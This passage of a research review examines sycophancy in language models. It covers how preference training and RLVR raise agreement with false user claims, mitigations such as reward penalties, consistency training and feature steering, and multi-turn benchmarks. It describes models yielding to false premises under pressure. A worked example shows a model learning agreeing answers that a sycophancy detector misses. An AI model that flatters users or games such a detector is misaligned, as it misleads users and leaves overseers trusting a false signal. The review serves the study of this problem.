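The models were no less confident when there was no cue, so a general loss of certainty doesn't explain the increase. The researchers then tested attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier positions. They ran the DPO checkpoint with the final checkpoint's attention patterns in six middle layers, and the final checkpoint with the DPO checkpoint's. If a cue adds 30 points in the DPO checkpoint and 36 in the final one, a swap that raises the DPO checkpoint to 34 has transferred two thirds of the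 difference. On new questions with suggested answers, the actual swaps transferred 61% to 73% of the difference in Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

The researchers had decided in advance that the six layers should have more than twice the effect of any control set. Tülu 3 failed this test because some of the random control sets included layer 17, which contains an important head, and those sets moved 63% to 74% of the difference. The researchers then chose twenty new random sets for each model that avoided the layers already implicated, and all of them moved less than 30%. The result is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning changed how the middle of the network uses the cue, but it rests on fewer than 60 questions per model, and the researchers kept their advance rules in a private log without external timestamps.

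One possible explanation is that RLVR rewards close attention to the prompt. Everything in a typical mathematics problem helps to solve it, and a task such as "answer in exactly three paragraphs" rewards a model for following every instruction. A model trained this way may also give more weight to a user's suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". Training doesn't penalize this if the prompts never contain false suggestions.

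Results from Huang and Cai loosely fit this idea. They examined versions of OLMo 3 7B that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Knowing which questions the base model was vulnerable on removed 94% of the remaining error in predicting the pattern for the version trained on mathematics, 91% for code, and only 33% for instruction following. Training on instruction following therefore changed the pattern far more than training on mathematics or code, but these figures don't show whether it made the model yield more overall.

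The format of the tests may also exaggerate the increase. RLVR often trains models to reason before they answer, but Gupta and colleagues mostly tested them without letting them reason first. They compared answers with and without reasoning only once, using Tülu 3 8B and questions it answered correctly without a cue. The table shows how often the model abandoned its correct answer when another was suggested.

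| Questions | Immediate answer, after DPO | Immediate answer, after RLVR | With reasoning, after DPO | With reasoning, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 79% | 90% | 19% | 1% |
| Knowledge | 88% | 96% | 63% | 65% |

On arithmetic, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) made immediate answers easier to sway but made answers given after reasoning almost impossible to sway. A model can recompute a sum whatever the user says, but reasoning protects it less when it has to recall the answer, such as the capital of Australia. Immediate answering doesn't fully explain the rise in sycophancy, because OLMo 3's sycophancy score on factual questions also rose in a test that let the model write out its reply.

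OLMo 3's large increase on the opinion test may have other causes. The test discards replies that take no clear side, so the score can change if reinforcement learning makes a model take sides on questions where it used to hedge. And if the final stage included any open-ended tasks graded by a language model, that stage could again have trained OLMo 3 to satisfy a rater's preferences.

Running RLVR from the same DPO checkpoint on different sets of tasks would help separate these explanations. One set could include false suggestions from users, so that a model earned the reward only by ignoring them. If the main problem is that current tasks never penalize following a bad suggestion, RLVR on this set should weaken the effect of cues instead of strengthening it.

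## Methods for training models to hold to the truth

### Adding users who are wrong

If a model's training data contains few mistaken users, an obvious remedy is to add some. Jerry Wei and colleagues did this in a 2023 study of Google's PaLM models, fine-tuning models on generated examples in which a user's opinion has no bearing on the right answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that such fine-tuning can reduce models' agreement with users' opinions on language-processing tasks.

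*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied the same method to SmolLM, a small open model. Each training question appeared both with and without context meant to sway the model, and the target was always the correct answer. On 100 test questions, the sycophancy rate fell from 24% to 1%, and neither of the paper's two accuracy scores fell. With so few questions, the true rate after training could be as high as about 5%. The test questions also came from the same collection as the training questions, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would respond to users who make other kinds of claims or keep arguing.

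The mix of correct and mistaken users in the training data matters as much as the number of examples. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, made models sycophantic by training them only on correct agreement. In their examples, a user correctly proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. When users later proposed wrong answers, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, many of the trained models confirmed those too. Nothing in the training data had rewarded checking the answer. A dataset in which users are always wrong could instead teach a model to contradict everyone, which would produce the damage that *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* warns about. Training data should therefore probably include both users who are right and users who are wrong, as a fair test should.

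Developers could also remove agreeable examples from existing data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* argues that prevention should begin with selecting data for pretraining and SFT, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest auditing and reweighting preference datasets. However, sycophancy can survive careful filtering. Pulipaka and colleagues cite two studies in which it did, one by Blank and colleagues using DPO and one by Engels and Nanda using SFT, and conclude that no remedy at the training stage is yet established. A filter for agreeable language would also have found little to remove in the experiment where 200 programming examples made a base model follow cues in chat format.

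A more elaborate approach trains the model's reasoning as well as its answers. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) uses prompts in which a user challenges a correct answer or the question contains an error. A tree search explores different lines of reasoning from each prompt and scores the progress at every step. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for useful steps and for its final answer. In principle, this could catch a user's influence early, such as when the model's reasoning has begun to favor Sydney as Australia's capital but it hasn't yet given an answer.

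### A penalty for agreeing

Changing the reward attacks the amplification directly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. They derive the smallest penalty that stops preference training from increasing agreement:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

Here $m_1$ is the average weight $e^{\beta r}$ of the agreeing answers under the starting policy, and $m_0$ is the same average for the correcting answers.

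In the earlier Sydney example, the starting policy agrees 30% of the time, agreement earns 1.0, correction earns 0.5, and $\beta$ is 2. The average weights are $e^2$ and $e^1$, so their ratio is $e$, its logarithm is 1, and

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2} \times 1 = 0.5$$

The penalty lowers the reward for agreeing with a false claim from 1.0 to 0.5, the same as the reward for correcting it. Both kinds of answer then have equal weights, so the rate of agreement stays at 30% instead of rising to 54%.

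The penalty therefore only returns the model to its starting rate. A model that agreed with 30% of false claims before preference training still agrees with 30% of them afterwards. This is a serious limitation if SFT or pretraining produced most of the tendency to agree. A larger penalty would reduce agreement further, in this example to 14% with a penalty of 1.0 and to about 1% with a penalty of 2.4.

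The argument for the smaller penalty is that it disturbs the rest of training as little as possible. Of all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, it produces the one closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty lowers the reward for every agreeing answer by the same amount, so it doesn't change the relative odds among agreeing answers or among corrections. If raters prefer a clear correction to a rambling one, the model still learns to write the clear one. Where the reward already favors correction strongly enough to lower agreement, the penalty is zero and the improvement is preserved.

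The right penalty depends on how hard the developer optimizes. In the earlier case, nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0.41, the tenth earns −4.6, and corrections earn 0. Holding agreement at 30% requires a penalty of 0.08 at a $\beta$ of 0.2, and 0.36 at a $\beta$ of 2. The average rewards favor correction, so a developer who looked only at them would conclude that no penalty was needed.

A separate penalty for every prompt would also take a lot of work and might not work on new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues derive a version with one penalty for all false claims. This version keeps only the average rate of agreement steady. Suppose the model starts at 30% agreement on every prompt, but the reward is 0.5 higher for agreement on half of them and 0.5 higher for correction on the rest. Without a penalty, training with a $\beta$ of 2 raises agreement to 54% on the first half and lowers it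 to 14% on the second, for an average of 34%. A shared penalty of about 0.1 brings the average back to 30%, but the model still agrees 49% of the time on the first half.

Both versions apply only to prompts that contain a false claim, so someone has to decide which claims are false before training begins. This is easy for claims about capital cities, but a disputed medical claim could be mislabeled as false, and training would then penalize the model for agreeing with a user who was right.

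Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. The closest evidence they cite is from Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who used a linear probe to detect agreement and subtracted the probe's signal from the reward. Using the adjusted reward to choose the best of several answers reduced sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues consider such reductions relatively straightforward when the detector is reliable. They consider it harder to say whether sycophancy can be reduced without losing the other benefits of preference training, and they leave measuring any such loss to later work.

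### Why a detector can fail under training

To apply the penalty, a developer needs a detector for answers that agree with the user. It could be another language model acting as a judge, a small classifier trained for the purpose, or a probe on a model's activations. The output of any of these is a proxy for agreement, and as with any proxy, the model can learn to lower the detector's score without agreeing less.

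Suppose a detector catches 90% of agreeing answers and misses the rest, perhaps because they only imply that the claim is true, as in "Sydney has everything you'd expect of a national capital." The starting policy gives detected agreement a probability of 27%, undetected agreement 3%, and correction 70%. The rewards are the same as before, and the penalty is 2.4.

| Optimization strength β | Agreement the detector reports | Actual agreement |
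|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | 27% | 30% |
| 1 | 5% | 11% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 34% |

At first the penalty reduces agreement with false claims, though by less than the detector's results indicate. With more optimization, agreeing answers that the detector misses become more common because they still receive the full reward of 1.0. Actual agreement ends up higher than before training, even though the detector no longer finds the problem. This can happen without any intention to deceive, since training reinforces whichever answers score well.

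The example assumes that the detector misses a fixed set of answers. A developer could retrain it on new mistakes, but would first have to find them another way. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing against a noisy detector risks exploiting its errors. Pulipaka and colleagues make the same point about the judge in their FIGS benchmark. They argue that if developers used the judge as a reward model or a data filter, models would learn to satisfy the rules as the judge applies them. They therefore release the benchmark for evaluation, not as a training target.

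Detectors can also wrongly penalize honest agreement. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a sycophancy probe on conversations in which a professor states a belief and asks for the model's view. In 29% of the examples labeled as not sycophantic, the professor was right and the model agreed. These replies read just like sycophantic ones, so a probe that only recognized agreement would mislabel them. Training a model against a detector that hadn't learned from such examples could teach the model to avoid agreeing even when the user is right.

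### Training for the same answer with and without the claim

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not the user suggests an answer, so it needs neither an agreement detector nor an answer key. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model first answers a plain question, such as what the capital of Australia is. The developer then adds a cue, such as "I think it's Sydney", and uses SFT to train the model to give its original answer to the new prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT), a 2025 variant by Irpan and colleagues, instead trains the model to have the same internal activations on the part that both prompts share.

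Consistency training uses the model's own answer as the target, so it can only make that answer more stable. If the model wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital when the user hasn't suggested an answer, the training teaches it to keep saying Sydney to a user who suggests Canberra.

Developers can't anticipate everything users will say, so the method is practical only if training on some cues protects against others. The study by Gupta and colleagues gives some reason to expect this. They chose attention heads without using one type of cue, then reset those heads on answers that the omitted cue had changed. This reversed 60% to 98% of the changes in the two models tested. If different cues act through the same heads, training against one may weaken the effect of the rest. It may not protect against a bare "Are you sure?", which acts partly through different heads.

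Africa and Mani tested BCT, ACT and five other consistency methods on models they had first made to misbehave in a particular way. In those five, a model generates its own training targets, for example by choosing the answer it is most confident in or by revising a draft. Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but it usually made sycophancy worse. ACT raised the sycophancy rate by 18.8 percentage points on average and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points on average but lowered it in 7 of its 20 runs, a split that could be due to chance.

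Consistency training raised the sycophancy rate by an average of 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 models built from base checkpoints, but lowered it by 0.2 points in those built from Meta's instruction-tuned checkpoints. Africa and Mani infer that RLHF protects against the increase, but the instruction-tuned models had also been through SFT, so it's unclear from this comparison which stage provided the protection.

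Africa and Mani attribute the increase to the answers that the models were trained to be consistent with. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary assistants, which usually answer plain questions honestly. Africa and Mani started with models that were already sycophantic, and say that these models' answers to plain prompts were often sycophantic too. This explanation doesn't fit their sample prompt well, because the prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and gives the model no claim to agree with. Perhaps the models had picked up a habit of confirming and praising that appeared even in answers to prompts like this.

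In the control experiment, training models on a single answer of their own to each prompt, with no scoring or selection, hardly changed sycophancy (−0.7 points). Revising drafts raised it by 7.8 points, choosing the most confident answer raised it by 4.2, and choosing answers with a public reward model also raised it. Selection therefore seems to cause much of the increase, as the theory of amplification predicts if agreeing answers score well. The paper recommends reducing sycophancy before applying consistency training. The evidence is more encouraging for a developer starting from a typical assistant, but an average change of −0.2 points doesn't suggest that the training cures sycophancy.

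### Changing selected parts of a model

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, including those behind abilities the developer wants to keep. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* proposes "pinpoint tuning", which trains only the attention heads that most affect how a model responds to a challenge. Changing fewer weights should cause fewer side effects. But the weight-copying experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggested that the heads that carry a user's influence may not be where training introduced the fault. Training those heads might still help if it made them discount input from other layers.

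Another approach intervenes while a model is learning from bad examples. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) collected 1,400 pairs of responses for each of three Qwen3.5 base models, each pair with a sycophantic and an independent answer to the same request. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of simpler features, to identify the feature that differed most between the sycophantic and independent answers.

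Next they fine-tuned each model on 1,000 deliberately sycophantic responses mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones, and added the sycophancy feature to its activations throughout. The idea is that the added feature already pushes the model toward sycophantic answers, so the weights have less need to learn to produce them. After training, the researchers removed the feature and tested what remained. (Adding the same feature while a finished model writes its answers has the opposite effect and makes them more sycophantic.)

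In the largest model (35 billion parameters), the method produced a sycophancy rate of about 33% on 400 test prompts, 53.5 points lower than the roughly 86% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same responses. "Sycophancy" here means excessive flattery or validation, and false factual premises were only one of seven kinds of prompt. The method limits how much sycophancy a model picks up from bad data, but doesn't necessarily reduce it below the base model's level. It would be most useful to a developer who suspects that a dataset contains sycophantic responses but can't filter them out.

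Stronger injections made some models' answers repetitive or unclear. In the 35-billion-parameter model, strong injections of random features could reduce sycophancy as much as injecting the chosen feature. At lower strengths, the chosen feature gave clearer control than random features in all three models.

Reducing sycophancy did not consistently make the models refuse more harmful requests, although the researchers had hoped it would. On 296 such requests, refusals rose by 1.7 points in the largest model and fell by 7.1 points in the smallest, even though the smallest model's sycophancy had dropped by 43.0 points. The benefit was clearer when the request came with praise, expressions of trust or disappointment. Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic responses had lowered the largest model's refusals under this kind of pressure by 27.7 points, and a selected version trained with the feature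 recovered about 95% of the loss. Resisting pressure and recognizing harm thus seem to be partly separate abilities, and progress on one is weak evidence of progress on the other.

Gupta and colleagues reduced the influence of users' suggestions without training, by multiplying the model's attention to the suggestion by a factor between 0 and 1 while the model runs. At a factor of 0, the model behaves as if the user had suggested nothing. In Gemma 2 2B, a factor of 0.1 removed 75% of the wrong answers that mistaken suggestions had added, but it also removed 76% of the accuracy that correct suggestions had added. In a smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding reductions were 85% and 60%.

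A lower factor reduces the user's influence regardless of what the user says. The models themselves are poor at judging which suggestions deserve weight. When Gupta and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a wrong suggestion that began "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong", it still chose the suggested option on 71% of 80 questions, compared with 14% when nobody suggested it. A good remedy would give less weight to this user and more to one with evidence. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Yinghao He and colleagues, *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026), that uses attention steering against both sycophancy and stubbornness.

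Scaling attention also requires knowing which words to discount, which is simple when a test uses a standard sentence but harder when real users mix claims, evidence and instructions. Another test blocked attention to the user's challenge and to the assistant's reply to it in six layers. The share of correct answers that the model took back fell from 37% to 0% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 36% to 1% in Gemma 2 2B. Blocking the same text in six random layers had no effect. This is good evidence that the challenge acts through the original six layers, but blocking attention this way would make a deployed assistant much less useful, because it couldn't read its user's objections.

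The same study tested whether making a model more confident would make it less likely to follow cues. Models follow cues less often on questions where they initially favor the correct answer by a wider margin. However, pushing their activations along a direction associated with confidence changed their confidence in all 13 settings but reduced cue-following in only some. Confidence and resistance to cues may both come from knowing the subject well, in which case raising confidence alone would do little.

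### How current models hold up

Developers' published sycophancy rates are hard to compare. Anthropic's figure for conversations with pushback, for example, depends on who its users are and how it judges replies. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) argues that a rate can't be interpreted apart from the test that produced it. The study gave eleven frontier models the same earlier answer with and without a line of pushback after it. The models' ranking when the user stated an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to their ranking when the user only challenged the answer. In the most affected models, about half of the total effect came from questions they answered with certainty without pushback. A developer who trained a model only on difficult questions, or against only one kind of pushback, could therefore miss much of the problem.

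Long conversations are a harder test. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial models 100 questions that each rest on a false premise, such as the belief that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who never gives in and responds to each reply with a new argument. Each conversation ended when the model asserted the false premise outright as a general truth, or after 25 replies. The table gives the share of questions on which each model later asserted the premise, excluding those it got wrong in its first reply.

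| Model | After 4 challenges | After 9 challenges | After 24 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23% | 44% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 61% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 74% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 93% | 97% |

A test that stopped after four challenges would have shown similar results for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini, but after nine, Gemini had given in on nearly every question.

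Few real users argue through 24 challenges, and the simulated user was unusually skillful. When fixed scripts replaced the adaptive challenges, DeepSeek's collapse rate at the fifth reply was 20%, compared with 50% in the full test (both figures include questions it got wrong at first). The simulated user also had to bring up something new each time, so some models may have been persuaded by bad arguments instead of yielding to insistence. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own score. A human who checked 50 of the judge's verdicts on these questions agreed with 86% of them.

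Emotional appeals were the most effective tactic. Across this test and a companion test on stereotypes, the model's position weakened on 44.3% of the turns that used one, compared with 20.0% for fallacious appeals to logic and 21.6% for plain disagreement. The difference may not be entirely due to the tactic, because the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have used emotional appeals more often when the model's position was already weakening.

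In the companion test, the user pressed a stereotype about a group of people instead of a factual error. GPT-5.6 Terra endorsed the stereotype within 25 replies in 20% of conversations and Claude in 21%, far less often than they accepted false facts. Tang and colleagues suggest the gap arises because developers train models not to endorse stereotypes but do not give them comparable training in defending a correct fact against a persistent user. If so, suitable training could make models accept false facts much less often. But the two sets of questions differ in other ways, and stereotypes may be easier for a model to recognize than obscure false premises.

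Pulipaka and colleagues' FIGS benchmark covers newer models in shorter and more ordinary conversations. It counts unwarranted praise and one-sided advice as sycophancy, as well as giving in to pressure. On its 390 sycophancy scenarios, failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the model's first reply. These rates describe difficult cases because the researchers drafted two versions of every scenario and, when only one made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail, kept that one.

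The researchers also tested whether a system prompt could reduce the failures. One prompt told the models to put accuracy first. Another, which they tried on four models, combined similar rules with instructions to be warm and to recognize what the user had disclosed. They used a further 110 scenarios to measure whether replies ignored, distorted or overrode what users had shared about their feelings and choices.

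| Model | Prompt | Sycophantic | Ignored or misrepresented the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| | Accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| | Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |

A few paragraphs of instruction therefore reduced sycophancy as much as many training methods reportedly do. The models could evidently resist users' false claims but did not do so by default. The accuracy prompt also made the models colder, which a test of sycophancy alone would have missed. The prompt for accuracy and warmth avoided most of that coldness, but it was tuned by hand against the benchmark's own rules, so it may do less well elsewhere.

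None of the models broke the benchmark's rule about revising a position when new evidence warrants it, under either the ordinary prompt or the accuracy prompt. This is mildly reassuring evidence that the models aren't stubborn, but a rule that no model breaks can't distinguish a model that weighs evidence well from one that has become slightly too slow to change its mind.

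## Whether training removes the tendency or only masks it

After training, a model that used to agree that Sydney is Australia's capital may correct the user instead. Its sycophancy rate has fallen, but the tendency to agree may remain. At least four outcomes are consistent with a lower rate, and to tell them apart, researchers have to change the kind of pressure on the model, train it further, examine its internal workings or measure other behaviors.

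### Four possible outcomes

| Outcome | What training has done | What one would then expect |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Eliminated the tendency | No form of pressure brings it back, and neither does a little further training |
| Suppressed | Made the tendency less likely to change the answer | It returns under new pressure or after light retraining |
| Rerouted | Shifted the tendency to other components | Switching off the components that used to carry it has little effect, but switching off others does |
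| Displaced | Turned the tendency into another behavior | The model endorses fewer false claims but evades, flatters or omits corrections more often |

These outcomes can overlap. A model might stop endorsing false claims in its first reply but flatter the user more and still give in after five messages.

Training can suppress the tendency without a hidden mechanism. Yao and colleagues found that post-training increases the margin by which a model favors its own answer. A user's claim then changes fewer answers even if it influences the model just as strongly, and a more persuasive user can still sway it.

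Removal is the hardest outcome to prove because no test covers every kind of pressure. Even if a model never yields in 100 conversations that test one kind, its true rate of yielding to that kind could be as high as about 3%.

### Two versions of Llama

Pandey claims that alignment training "masks but does not remove" the circuit behind sycophancy. This circuit consists of the error-detecting heads Pandey found. The main evidence comes from two Llama models. Meta built both on the same base weights but post-trained them differently.

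| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with users' false claims | 39% | 3.5% |
| Heads in the top 72 on both tasks | 57 | 51 |
| Rise in agreement after ablation | 10.5 points | 27 points |
| Agreement after ablation | 49.5% | 30.5% |

The ablation removes the direction for users' false claims. Pandey concludes that the new post-training weakened the path to agreement, but that the model still detects errors and this detection influences its answer more than before. The comparison doesn't isolate which part of Meta's post-training caused the change.

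The head counts also give only the overlap between two tasks within each model. They don't show how many of the older model's 57 heads are among the newer model's 51, though many probably are, since the models share their base weights.

The larger problem is that a developer would want to keep these heads. A model can't reliably correct a user who names Sydney unless some part of it detects the error. Silencing the heads made Gemma-2-2B far more sycophantic, so training that eliminated them could have the same effect.

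The heads also persisted in a second comparison, where sycophancy rose. Zephyr, a version of Mistral 7B with further DPO training, is 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original, yet the correlation between the head rankings for the two tasks hardly changed (0.846 before, 0.848 after). Because the heads persisted both when sycophancy fell tenfold in Llama and when it more than tripled in Mistral, their persistence can't show that the newer Llama still has a hidden tendency to agree.

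### Whether the override survives

To show that training has only masked sycophancy, we would need evidence of the override, the later computation that makes a model agree while an internal signal still marks the claim as false. The jump in agreement after ablation isn't evidence of this, because ablation removes the signal. Without the signal, the model has less reason to treat the claim as false, so even a model with no sycophantic tendency might agree, just as it agrees with a user who correctly says that Australia's capital is Canberra.

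Ablation had a larger effect in the newer of the two Llama models. The newer model's lower starting rate left more room for a rise, which could explain part of the difference but not all of it, because ablation produced 28% of the largest possible increase in the newer model and 17% in the older one. The newer model therefore seems to rely more on its error signal when it resists false claims, which is an improvement.

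Even after ablation of the error signal, the newer model agreed with fewer false claims than the older one (30.5% versus 49.5%). If Meta's post-training had only strengthened the signal's influence, removing it should have brought the two rates closer together. Something else probably changed too, perhaps a general tendency to say yes.

Pandey also looked for the override by using the logit lens to compare prompts on which a model agreed with a false claim and prompts on which it disagreed. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference peaked at layer 19 of 26, where it was more than twice its final size. Mistral 7B showed a similar peak near the end. Pandey interprets this pattern as a sign that the model settles on the correct answer and then abandons it.

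That interpretation is doubtful. If a model first leaned toward the truth in both groups, the groups should look alike in the middle layers and separate later. An early peak in the difference between them means they had already separated. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was largest at the final layer, and Pandey suggests that in a model this large the override is spread across many components. The claim that training only masks the tendency rests mainly on Llama, but nobody has identified an override in the older model that researchers could look for in the newer one.

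### Training against sycophancy directly

Meta's update may have had many aims, so Pandey also trained two models specifically to resist false claims. The training used DPO on 1,000 pairs of answers to trivia claims. The preferred answer corrected the user in the half of the prompts where the user was wrong, and agreed in the half where the user was right. A sham version used the same prompts but picked the preferred answer at random, to show any effects of training that didn't depend on which answers were preferred.

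| | Mistral 7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate before training | 28% | 52% |
| Sycophancy rate after training | 2% | 28% |
| Probe score before training | 0.844 | 0.674 |
| Probe score after training | 0.836 | 0.648 |
| Probe score after sham training | 0.843 | 0.676 |

The probe score is the AUROC of a probe trained on users' claims and tested on isolated statements. Pandey decided in advance to treat changes of less than 0.05 as no change, and both models' scores changed by less than that. The result is clearer for Mistral, because Gemma's score was not far above chance.

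This experiment shows that DPO can reduce sycophancy without much change to the error signal. Like the Llama comparison, it doesn't show whether an override remains, because a model that still detects errors and has started to act on them would produce the same numbers.

The test was also narrow. Training and testing used the same wording, in which the user states an answer and asks "Am I correct?" Only 50 of the 100 held-out prompts contained a wrong opinion. If the sycophancy rates were calculated from those 50, Mistral's 2% represents one sycophantic answer, and its true rate could be as high as about 11%.

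Pandey's warning about fragility is more convincing than the claim that training only masks the tendency. If training leaves the error signal intact and changes only how later components use it, a prompt that restores the old path could bring back agreement. The change may be easy to reverse, because each training run took no more than an hour and adjusted only a small part of the attention weights. The heads can also help produce agreement, as they did in Qwen3-8B. Pandey presents the fragility as a possibility and doesn't test it.

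### Pressure that training did not cover

If training only masks sycophancy, a new kind of pressure should expose it. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) tests this on models trained by reinforcement learning to resist claims backed by authority. Their training included no factual multiple-choice questions with a suggested wrong answer. The researchers then tested the models on questions adapted from Sharma and colleagues, including follow-up challenges to the model's answer.

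In the Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models, training reduced the rate of giving in to follow-up pressure by only 1 to 4 percentage points. The paper argues that the consistent direction of these changes shows that training affected a general mechanism of social agreement. That may be right, but improvements this small leave most of the behavior in place unless it was already rare. The experiment did not test pressure that builds over several messages without an explicit claim, or deliberate attempts to make the model give in.

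These results are better described as limited transfer than as a relapse, because training had never much reduced yielding under follow-up pressure. The difference may hardly matter to a developer, since in either case a test based on the training prompts would make the model seem more resistant than it will be with users.

Small changes in phrasing might have a similar effect. Yao and colleagues cite work by Dubois and colleagues in which models gave in more to statements than to questions, and more when the user expressed certainty. Pandey's training prompts all ended in a question, so a natural next test would be a prompt in which the user asserts that Sydney is the capital of Australia without asking a question.

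Training can make models better at resisting users' false claims in longer conversations if it targets such conversations. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) reports that a fine-tuning method called Pressure-Tune made models of several families and sizes more resistant to misleading users in conversations about science questions, with little change in accuracy. Pinpoint tuning also increased resistance but often reduced accuracy substantially. This is good evidence that training can suppress the tendency beyond a single reply, but it doesn't show that training removes it, because the tests involved the kind of pressure that the training was meant to counter.

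Some multi-turn tests can't distinguish resistance from rigidity. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* includes an experiment with conversations of five user messages, in which the model answers true or false or chooses between two options. The debate portion has no correct answers, and the model scores well by repeating its first choice. In the stereotype portion, the right answer is always "false". The paper acknowledges that a model that never varied its answer would do well on both. The false-premise portion has an answer key, so it is the more useful measure of sycophancy in the narrow sense.

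In Pulipaka and colleagues' benchmark, failures became more common with every reply, and the fifth reply accounted for 31% of those the judge cited. The system prompt that put accuracy first made failures much rarer, but those that remained followed almost the same pattern, with 33% in the fifth reply. This shows that an intervention can greatly reduce failures while the remaining ones still build up over a conversation, but the intervention was a prompt, so the result doesn't show what training would do.

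Pandey tested only single replies, so Llama-3.3-70B's 3.5% result can't be used to predict how it would respond to a user who keeps insisting. Tang and colleagues note that several earlier benchmarks used either one follow-up, a fixed series of rebuttals, or about five messages. Running their longer, adaptive test before and after training against sycophancy would be a much stronger check of whether the training had removed the tendency.

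### Relapse after further training

Developers usually keep training a model after one improvement, so its resistance to sycophancy also has to last through later stages. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) show in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that later training can raise sycophancy even when its examples look harmless. They challenged OLMo 3 7B's correct answers to 1,000 questions with 11 different messages, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time. After direct preference optimization, the rate was 32%, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards left it about the same.

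The DPO data contained almost nothing that resembled the test. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact. In those 11, the user typically asked the model to include something it had missed, and both the preferred and the rejected answer complied.

Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to how OLMo's developers had made about half of the pairs. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer, and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model writes better answers, but it was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to pushback. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. When one model writes all of each kind, the reward that best explains the pairs is

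$$\log \frac{p_{\text{preferred}}(y)}{p_{\text{rejected}}(y)}$$

where the two probabilities are those that the writers of the preferred and rejected answers assign to a response $y$. Blank and colleagues approximate the part of this reward that concerns sycophancy by the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates. For a ratio of 22.5 this is 3.1, which pushes the student toward giving in. If the models swap roles it is −3.1, which pushes the other way.

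Across 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of writers, this logarithm explained 76% of the variation in sycophancy rates. The rate reached 35% with OLMo's original pairs alone and fell to 0.6% when the same pairs were reversed. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers produced less than half the increase from DPO, so the contrast between the answers matters more than their content.

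A rate of 0.6% doesn't show that training removed the tendency, because a model that never changed its answers would score even lower on this test. Reversing the pairs also trains the model to prefer a much weaker model's answers, which would probably make its other answers worse.

The experiment shows how a relapse could happen, though it doesn't strictly demonstrate one, because OLMo's SFT model had not first learned to resist pressure. A developer could train a model to correct users, run DPO on neutral-looking pairs like these, and lose much of the gain without finding a bad example in the data. In the experiment, removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, chosen by a method that works for other unwanted behaviors, had only a weak effect.

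How serious the problem looks depends on the test. In the earlier comparison of training stages, which used longer rebuttals, OLMo 3's factual score rose by only 3.3 points after the same kind of DPO training. In Blank and colleagues' test, Tülu 3, whose developers drew its training answers from a varied pool of models, became slightly less sycophantic after DPO. When Blank and colleagues rewrote its preference pairs with the two Qwen models, its sycophancy rate more than doubled.

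The warmth experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closer to a relapse test because it started with finished assistants and made them agree with more false beliefs. But the instructions for rewriting the replies included validating the user's feelings, so the training encouraged approval in the wider sense. As with OLMo, nobody had first measured a reduction in these models' sycophancy that the fine-tuning could undo.

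Gupta and colleagues provide further evidence that small changes can be enough to produce the tendency. Besides their experiment with 200 ordinary examples, they added one direction to the activations of the Llama 3.1 8B base model at a single layer. The model then chose the wrong option suggested by a cue on 87% of prompts, compared with 78% for the assistant the direction came from. The altered model was also less accurate without cues, so part of the effect may be general disruption. Because this was a base model, the result shows how easily the tendency can appear. It is unknown whether it would reappear as easily in a resistant model.

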